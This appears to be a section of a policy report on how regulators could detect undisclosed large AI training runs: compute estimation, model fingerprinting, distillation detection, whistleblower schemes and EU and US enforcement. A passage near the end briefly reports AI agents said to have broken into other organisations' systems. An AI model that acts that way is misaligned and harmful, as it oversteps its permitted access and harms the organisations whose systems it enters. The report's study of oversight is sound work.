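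Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware if the developer has described it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model trained on many Nvidia V100 chips for a combined total of roughly 2,500 chip-days. At the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count parameters and tokens when it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation.

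Many developers disclose none of this, but the speed at which a service generates text gives a rough clue to the model's size, because the chips normally read every active parameter from memory for each new token. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second. If they generate one answer at 100 tokens a second, they can read at most 270 gigabytes per token, or 270 billion active parameters stored at one byte each. But outsiders rarely know which chips a service uses, and eight B200s would raise the limit to 640 billion. Some services also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes the limit meaningless. Price is a weaker clue, since a cheap service may have a small model or be subsidized by investors. Neither speed nor price reveals the number of training tokens.

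The remaining option is to infer computation from test scores:

1. The analyst collects benchmark scores for many models whose training computation is known.
2. For each benchmark, the analyst fits an S-shaped curve of score against computation.
3. The analyst finds the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score and reads off the computation.
4. The analyst combines the results from all the benchmarks and checks whether they hold up when some scores are left out.

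Epoch AI has used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It works best when the comparison models used computation about as efficiently as the undisclosed one.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence ratings, each with a 90% confidence interval. The last column below applies these intervals to the 400-billion-parameter example.

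| Rating | Typical basis | Margin | Range for an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published figures, or known hardware with only the utilisation guessed | 3 times either way | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format | 10 times | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Plausible guesses about the hardware and training time | 31 times | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^27 |

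Only a "confident" estimate would put this model clearly above the European threshold. Under any of the three ratings, the model could also have passed the American threshold of 10^26. A confident estimate would have to be at least 3 × 10^26, and a speculative one at least 3.1 × 10^27, for the whole interval to lie above the American threshold. Epoch AI rates its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

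The ratings also depend on developers publishing honest figures. A developer could report half its true token count, and an outsider with the finished model would be unlikely to notice.

It is easy to overestimate the training compute of sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. An analyst who counted all of them would estimate its training compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Someone who can only send questions to a model may not know that it is sparse.

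Distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", mainly distorts estimates of training computation based on test scores. The student can score far better than its own computation would suggest, so the estimate comes out too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of how scores relate to computation, leaves analysts to decide whether to include distilled models. It also warns that better algorithms bias a curve fitted across all models, because newer models need less computation for the same score.

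Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an underestimate. Developers seldom publish how much computation it takes, and an estimate from pre-training tokens leaves it out, although the state laws count it. Another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the 400-billion-parameter model to the American threshold without changing its published size or token count.

Even specialists' comparisons mix different stages of training. The technical report for a small language model, *Limite 1B* (2026), plots the model's training computation against that of several rivals. The figure for Limite leaves out reinforcement learning. One rival's figure covers only a single late stage of training, and another's is calculated as if the model had been trained on the same number of tokens as the previous generation. All this is in the report's notes, but a regulator who copied the numbers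 from the chart would be comparing figures that measure different things.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or outputs that shows which model it was derived from. A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, and the traces these numbers leave in the finished weights are the most reliable fingerprint.

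Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. The tester takes the same layer from two models. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and each unit has its own row of weights.
2. The tester pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other.
3. If one model descends from the other, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the models started separately, the pairs come out in random order.
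4. The tester measures how closely the pairs follow the original order and combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models.

The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread as chance predicts, so a tester can set the false-alarm rate by choosing the cut-off. A cut-off of 1% would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a hundred. A cut-off of one in a billion would still have caught every related pair, and at that cut-off a regulator could compare a suspect model to thousands of others with hardly any risk of a false match.

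Further training did little to hide the relationship. The test still easily linked Llemma, one of the models, to its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2, even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. When Zhu and colleagues trained two almost identical models on the same data from different random starts, the test did not link them.

This basic test fails if somebody alters the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that also works on models of different designs. It again caught all 69 related pairs. It also detected the relationship in all 32 attempts to disguise a model, each of which affected one of the model's 32 layers. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, though the test behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

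A match with a known model is often evidence that a company did not hide a large training run. A company whose model descends from Llama, for example, probably did not pay for the original run. It may still have duties if its changes exceeded the European one-third limit for modifications. Llemma's extra training would be just over that limit if its ancestor had been large enough for the rule to apply.

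A model that matches no known model is more interesting, because somebody must have trained it from scratch. The developer could be the company itself or a third party that sold or leaked the weights. A distilled model also counts as unrelated to its teacher, since it learned from the teacher's answers rather than starting from its weights.

### When only the answers are available

Most commercial developers keep their weights secret and let customers send questions through an application programming interface (API). Investigators then have to compare the model's answers with those of other models, looking for similarities that suggest the models are related.

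*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model was derived from a particular parent model. The tester sends both models the same prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester also compares the suspect with models that can't be its parent. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches the closest unrelated model.

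*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the order of the training data instead. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. If a suspect model tends to assign higher probability to the late passages from another model's training than to the early ones, it probably descends from that model. The researchers tested more than 40 adapted versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most around one in 100 million in all but six cases, so a regulator using that cut-off would have caught about 85% of the descendants with almost no false alarms. However, the regulator would have needed the exact order of the original training data, which commercial developers don't publish.

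*Stemma* (2026) requires less from the suspect model's owner, because the tester needs only the text of the model's answers. The tester does need detailed access to the supposed parent model, including the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. The method also assumes that the suspect model's provider isn't filtering or changing answers to the test questions, which may not hold for a company under investigation.

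A developer can also plant a mark in its model before releasing it, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these planted marks, or watermarks, from natural fingerprints, which need no preparation. Watermarks are useful to a developer protecting its property, but a regulator would need the developer to share the secret and could not use the method on models released without a watermark.

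### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute over a Huawei model shows how hard it is to use an untested fingerprint to settle whether one model was derived from another. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a sparse model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller Alibaba model.

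Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* reported that HonestAGI had found what it called an "extraordinary correlation" between the two models. According to BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025), the similarity was in the distribution of the attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates different parts of a text. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) noted that a former Huawei employee also claimed Pangu reused parts of Qwen.

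On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the plagiarism accusations against its Pangu model. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, that the design contained important innovations, and that the model was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

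Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Two models with similar designs and data might have similarly distributed weights without sharing an ancestor, so a high correlation means little until someone measures how often unrelated models produce one. This evidence is weaker than Zhu and colleagues' unit-by-unit matching, which has a known false-alarm rate. Huawei issued a denial without training records that outsiders could check. No independent body appears to have ruled on the matter.

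An AI regulator would not have learned much about a reportable run from either answer. Even if all 72 billion parameters had been active and Huawei had used 15 trillion tokens, the training would have taken only 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If HonestAGI was right, Huawei probably used less computation than training the model from scratch would have required. Such an accusation could therefore help a company in a dispute over an undisclosed run, even though it would be the most damaging one in a copyright dispute.

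### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

Distillation leaves no inherited weights to compare, but a student may still favour its teacher's way of writing. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that investigators can identify the teacher if they also have an earlier version of the student. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how unexpected each answer is to both versions:

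score = average surprise of the earlier version − average surprise of the later version

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each token. The teacher whose answers show the largest drop in surprise from the earlier version to the later one gets the highest score.

The researchers distilled 24 small student models from three known teacher models and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Comparing raw probabilities without using the student's earlier version picked the right teacher for only two. When applied to real models, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

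These results are strong, but they come from an easy version of the problem. Each of the 19 students had a single teacher, and that teacher was always among the candidates. A commercial developer may use several teachers at different stages, and may never release an earlier version. The method also requires token probabilities, which an API may not provide. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that requires the student's weights but not the teacher's, so it may work when the suspected teacher is a closed commercial model.

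### What the teacher's owner can see

The company that runs the teacher has better evidence, because the student's developer has to send it millions of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, and for accounts that shared payment methods or acted at the same time. It then used IP addresses and request metadata to work out who was behind them. In Moonshot's case, some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

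The MiniMax case is the most useful precedent for a regulator because Anthropic says it detected the copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. All the other methods in this section need a finished model, but a provider can use its logs to detect copying during training.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much larger numbers. It described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Some companies also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. A provider can't easily trace those purchases, since the original users may have had no connection to the buyer.

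The US government made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that named six companies. The agencies advised American developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise, and to share what they find with one another and with cloud platforms. Some of the advisory's details may be unreliable, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period.

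In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90–99%. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. These figures don't show what share of distillation campaigns Anthropic detects, because it can't count the ones it misses. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its accusations.

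Even if regulators proved copying, they would learn little about the size of the training run. Suppose the 151 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, and Alibaba trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once. That would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Most of the computation would have gone into the model's earlier training, which doesn't appear in Anthropic's logs.

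### Models that stay inside the company

Every test on a finished model requires some access to it. The weights of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked, which let Zhu and colleagues confirm that it descended from Llama 2. If a developer trains a model of 10^26 FLOP, uses it only for its own research and the weights don't leak, outsiders have no weights to compare and no answers to study, so none of these methods can detect it.

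A company may also use a large internal model to teach a smaller one that it sells. Investigators could examine the smaller model closely and still not identify its teacher, because Rawat and colleagues' method compares the smaller model with answers from each candidate teacher, and nobody outside the company has the internal model's answers.

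## Whistleblowers and paid informants

Outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside a company, but the people who trained it know it exists. One engineer could tell a regulator which cluster the company used and for how long. But the engineer first has to recognise a violation, risk breaking a confidentiality agreement and find an office that will accept and understand the report.

### What an insider has to know

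To report an undisclosed run, an insider needs to know that the training passed the threshold, that the law required a declaration, and that the company didn't make one. Few employees know all three. An engineer who runs the cluster knows how many chips were used and for how many days but may not know about the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while a company lawyer knows what the company filed but may have to rely on the engineers for the amount of computation.

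*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the people who would probably know about different violations. For a hidden run on a known cluster, these include the researchers, the managers who ordered it and the staff who operate the cluster. For a secret data centre, the list also includes builders, chip and power suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. An electrician at the site might see thousands of AI chips without learning what they were for.

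Employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers under the Californian law, OpenAI and xAI. New York's public list will make this easier to find out from 2027, because employees can check whether their company has registered.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests showing employees their employer's declarations in confidence. An engineer who suspects nothing might still notice that a declaration leaves out a project they worked on. The proposal is for an international agreement, and no current AI law requires it.

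### Contracts and fear

AI companies have used contracts that discourage people from talking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. That July, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

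California now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop "covered" employees, broadly those who work on serious safety risks, from reporting violations to the authorities, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements if the person reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation. But these protections can't reassure employees who don't know about them.

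Fear of losing a job is harder to remove by law. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

AI staff may have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Much of their pay comes in shares they don't yet fully own, and many foreign researchers depend on their employer for their visas. The main federal bill doesn't protect visa status and leaves it unclear whether compensation would include unvested shares (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

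### Which schemes cover an unreported run

Four schemes are in force or before Congress. Only the European one clearly covers a failure to declare a large model.

| Scheme | Status | Who can use it | Reward | Is an unreported run covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees, but not contractors | None | Only if the company also broke another duty, such as publishing a transparency report |
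| EU AI Office channel | Open since November 2025, with legal protection since 2 August 2026 | People with a professional link to the developer | None | Yes, if the developer had to notify the Commission |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | None | Not by itself, as no federal law requires a declaration |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 | Almost anyone, including foreigners | 10–30% of the fine collected | Only if somebody broke export controls |

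SB 53 protects all employees who report a violation of the law. Covered employees can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An undisclosed training run doesn't meet that test merely because it is large, and it isn't itself a violation, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to declare runs.

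Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors. From January 2027, a large developer that operates in New York without registering will be breaking state law, so the whistleblower law should protect a contractor who reports it.

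The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act in any EU language. These breaches include failing to notify the Commission of a 10^25 FLOP model when required. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people who used the tool had no automatic legal protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026. Since then, at least those who work in the EU have had this protection.

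Many of the people who train the largest models work in California, where European protection is unlikely to help them. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of state and federal law, but not of the AI Act. A San Francisco engineer who tells Brussels about an unnotified model may therefore have little protection under either system, even if the violation is real and Brussels is the right authority to tell. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* quotes Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, making a similar point that American regulators also accept tips from people abroad whom they have little power to protect.

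The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond properly to a substantial danger. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add violations of state AI laws, so that the bill would also cover breaches of New York's registration duty. They also want the bill to protect outside evaluators, who may test a model under a partnership without being the developer's employees or contractors. The bill had not become law by mid-July 2026 and doesn't appear to have passed since.

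The fourth scheme, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would pay people whose information leads to a fine for breaking export controls. It passed the Senate unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved it. An employee who reported a Chinese developer's secret run in a Malaysian data centre could qualify only if the centre had received its chips without the licence now required.

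The bill generally excludes compliance staff and internal auditors from rewards, although they are among the few people who know both what a company did and what it filed. They become eligible if they report the problem internally and wait 120 days, which is longer than a 100-day training run. They can qualify sooner in some cases, such as when they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation.

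### What happens after the report arrives

Suppose an engineer tells a state office, "We used 16,000 B200s for 90 days." This comes to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just above the American threshold, but 9.8 × 10^25 at 35%, just below it. An official who can't do this calculation may discard a good report or pursue a weak one, and even an expert would need to ask the engineer about utilisation.

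The European channel has a secure inbox that lets officials ask follow-up questions while the whistleblower stays anonymous. According to eucrim, the AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can deal with the case. It should give feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases, by which time a 100-day training run may be over.

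In California, employees can call the attorney general's hotline, which passes reports to whichever authority seems appropriate. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialist help to judge AI risks. It also notes that the state's channels don't guarantee confidentiality, although the text of SB 53 in AGORA exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

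SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A report through this channel may correct an honest mistake, such as a filing nobody realised was due, but reporting is much riskier if senior managers chose to hide the run. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people can use the channel.

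An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The employee's right to sue is a stronger deterrent. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

One person's account is seldom enough, but the regulator can use it to decide where to look. If an engineer names the cloud provider and the dates of the training run, the provider's booking records can confirm or disprove the account.

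### Tips and rewards in other fields

Employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* found that tips exposed 43% of 1,921 cases and that about half of those tips came from employees. Many of the report's cases, however, involve staff stealing from their employer, who wants to hear about it. An undisclosed training run is more like the frauds in the first study, where an employee who spoke up was exposing the company itself.

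These percentages show how investigators learned of the frauds they found. They are not detection rates, because they don't measure how many frauds employees never reported.

The SEC opened its reward programme for informants in 2011 and made the first payment in 2012. The programme pays 10–30% of the penalties the SEC collects in cases above $1 million. In the 2023 fiscal year, it paid nearly $600 million to 68 people, which implies at least $2 billion in penalties. Tips rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to about 25,000 in 2024, but this increase is a poor measure of what the rewards achieved, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips.

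Evidence from health care suggests that rewards produce useful reports. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The Act covers much of health care because the government pays for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

Health care may differ in other ways, but a later study of lawsuits under the same act points in the same direction. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and that the government joined or settled a larger share of them. If rewards mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen. These results make it hard to maintain, as Britain's financial regulators did in 2014,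 that there is no evidence that rewards increase the number or quality of reports.

Applying the SEC's 10–30% reward to AI penalties would not always produce a large payment. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, so an informant would get $100,000 to $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If a company with €10 billion in turnover received the maximum fine, an informant's share would be €30–90 million, but the EU scheme offers no reward.

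### The chance that somebody talks

If *n* insiders each report independently with probability *q*, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 50 insiders and 99% with 500. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, which would give 94% and 99.5%. But the calculation should include only people who know enough to recognise the violation. If a company tells 500 people about the model but only ten about the missing declaration, the chance falls to about 10%.

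The 1% figure is illustrative, as nobody has measured how often AI staff would report. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues share managers, legal advice and a financial interest in the company, so they may all be unusually willing to talk or unusually loyal. In the table, *q* still averages 1% but varies between companies.

| How *q* varies between companies | 10 insiders | 50 insiders | 500 insiders |
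|---|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.1% in half of them, 1.9% in the other half | 9% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% in a tenth of them, zero in the rest | 7% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, adding 450 insiders makes almost no difference, because nobody at a loyal company would report. A regulator that relied on the simple formula would greatly overestimate its chance of learning about a run at a large company.

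A report may also not lead to an investigation. If only one in ten does, and each succeeds or fails independently, the first row's figure for 500 insiders falls from 99% to 39%. An office with no technical staff might misunderstand every report, in which case more informants wouldn't help.

The Volkswagen case suggests that a violation may go unreported when only a small group knows about it. From about 2009, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. Outside researchers uncovered the problem in 2014 by testing the cars on the road, and prosecutors later investigated dozens of people. The formula gives only a 33% chance of a report from 40 insiders if each has a 1% chance of reporting, so it isn't surprising that outsiders found the problem first.

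State secrecy can silence far larger groups. The Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in 1989, more than 15 years after the programme began. Most staff knew only their own part of the work, and the penalties for talking were severe. If 30,000 informed people had an even chance of producing at least one report, *q* would be about 0.002%.

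Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states. Rahman also argues that splitting a run over many sites makes a leak more likely, because more people have to install and maintain the equipment. In his model, a 10^25 FLOP run at sites with 16 chips each needs 34 sites on ordinary internet connections. The argument about leaks is a good one if the law requires owners to register small clusters, since a technician could report an unregistered one. It is weaker under today's laws, because the technician would have to know that the chips were training a reportable model.

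Automation may reduce the number of potential informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that some people would still manage the company and maintain its data centres even if AI systems did all the engineering. It suggests training those systems to report violations. A dishonest developer could remove that behaviour, but would need somebody to do it, and that person might become an informant.

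### What AI insiders have revealed so far

Insiders have exposed conduct that AI companies had kept quiet. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The newspaper reported the next month, citing people familiar with the matter, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and that the company had not told the public. A former Huawei employee also said that Huawei's Pangu model reused parts of Alibaba's Qwen, although Huawei denied copying.

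None of these cases involved a hidden training run, and no public case appears to have done so. The Microsoft case comes closest, since it involved the secret use of an unreleased model, but the existing AI laws didn't yet apply. Kokotajlo went to a newspaper rather than a regulator, and SB 53 still doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that there are no hidden runs. The European duty to notify is less than a year and a half old, New York's register hasn't opened, and regulators normally keep tips confidential. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about what covered employees have reported. This may give the first official indication of how many have come forward.

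## How a regulator turns suspicion into proof

A tip from an engineer or a gap in a cloud provider's records gives a regulator a suspect. To impose a fine, the regulator must prove that a particular model passed the threshold and that the company had a duty it didn't fulfil.

Suppose a developer from outside the EU sells a chatbot in Europe. A former employee says that the model has 400 billion parameters and that the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, but the European Commission has received no notification.

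### The European procedure

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers it could use in this case, all enforceable since August 2026.

| Step | What the Commission needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Independent experts with reasons to suspect that the model poses systemic risk | A reasoned case for acting |
| Designation (Article 52) | Evidence of the model's capabilities or reach | Systemic-risk duties for the provider from then on |
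| Request for information (Article 91) | A question relevant to the provider's compliance | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Inadequate documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model |
| Order (Article 93) | A breach, or serious concern about risk | Changes to the model, or its removal from the EU market |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

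The Commission doesn't have to wait for the panel. It could act directly on the employee's report.

Designation would bring the model under the rules without anyone proving how much computation went into it. The European Commission can rely on other criteria, such as the number of users, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But designation wouldn't prove that the company had broken the law by staying silent.

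A request for information is more likely to produce that proof. The Commission could ask for the company's calculation of its training computation, cloud invoices and training logs. Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider and doesn't mention cloud companies, so the Commission would probably have to get the invoices from the suspected company. The company can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If it has hidden a run, it must therefore admit it or risk a second violation, which may be easier to prove than the first.

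If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission can examine the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also appoint independent experts and make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the experts are testing. The weights would show the model's size and any known model it was derived from, but not the number of training tokens. The regulation also covers the infrastructure that hosts the model, but doesn't mention the cluster that trained it.

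Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the end of the violation if the violation was continuous. Each formal request restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. If failing to notify counts as a continuous violation, the Commission could still fine the company for a run discovered long after the training ended.

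### The first requests for information

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 1 September, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

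The Commission hasn't mentioned a missing notification in its reported statements, but it also hasn't named the companies or published its questions, so a missing notification remains possible. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. A developer that had failed to notify would probably be in that group. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria.

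Later requests concerned AI agents reported to have broken into other organisations' systems. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned both companies about these agents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission asked them for more details in November. The Commission already knew about both developers, so these cases don't show how it would handle one that had stayed silent.

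### New York, California and Illinois

New York divides the work between two offices. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, handles registration. It opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced ASSET, a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that ASSET will also provide technical expertise to other investigators in her office.

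Under the law published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large frontier developer that doesn't register, after notice and a hearing. It can also collect the developer's unpaid share of DIGIT's running costs. To win such a case, DIGIT would need evidence that the developer met the law's tests for computation, revenue and a connection to New York. The model in the European example is too small to be covered by the law.

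The attorney general can sue over other violations, such as failing to publish a required document or report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that ignored the law completely would probably face both kinds of penalty.

New York's AI law doesn't appear to give the Department of Financial Services or the attorney general a specific right to inspect a developer's computers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad powers to make and enforce rules, so it could perhaps require developers to keep computing records. The attorney general has a general power to issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or testify, when investigating repeated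 illegal conduct by a business. Because subpoenas can go to cloud providers as well as the suspected developer, New York may find it easier than the Commission to get independent invoices.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. An investigation could start with an employee's report or a public complaint like the Midas Project's, and the attorney general also has general subpoena powers. It is harder to link a training run to a violation, such as a missing transparency report, because an undeclared run doesn't break SB 53 by itself.

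In Illinois, the emergency management agency receives the registration statements, and the attorney general would presumably bring any lawsuits. Large developers there must also undergo outside audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records might notice a model that the company had never mentioned publicly, but one who only checks whether the company follows its safety framework could easily miss it. The audit would be much more useful for finding undisclosed runs if the auditor also compared the company's computing bills with its list of models. California is also planning independent audits, and StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September to introduce them faster.

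### Documents, logs and witnesses

In the European example, training the model would take about 10,500 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is about 25 million chip-hours, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the run should have left plenty of records.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | The company paid for 25 million H100 hours | Whether it trained one model, trained several or served users |
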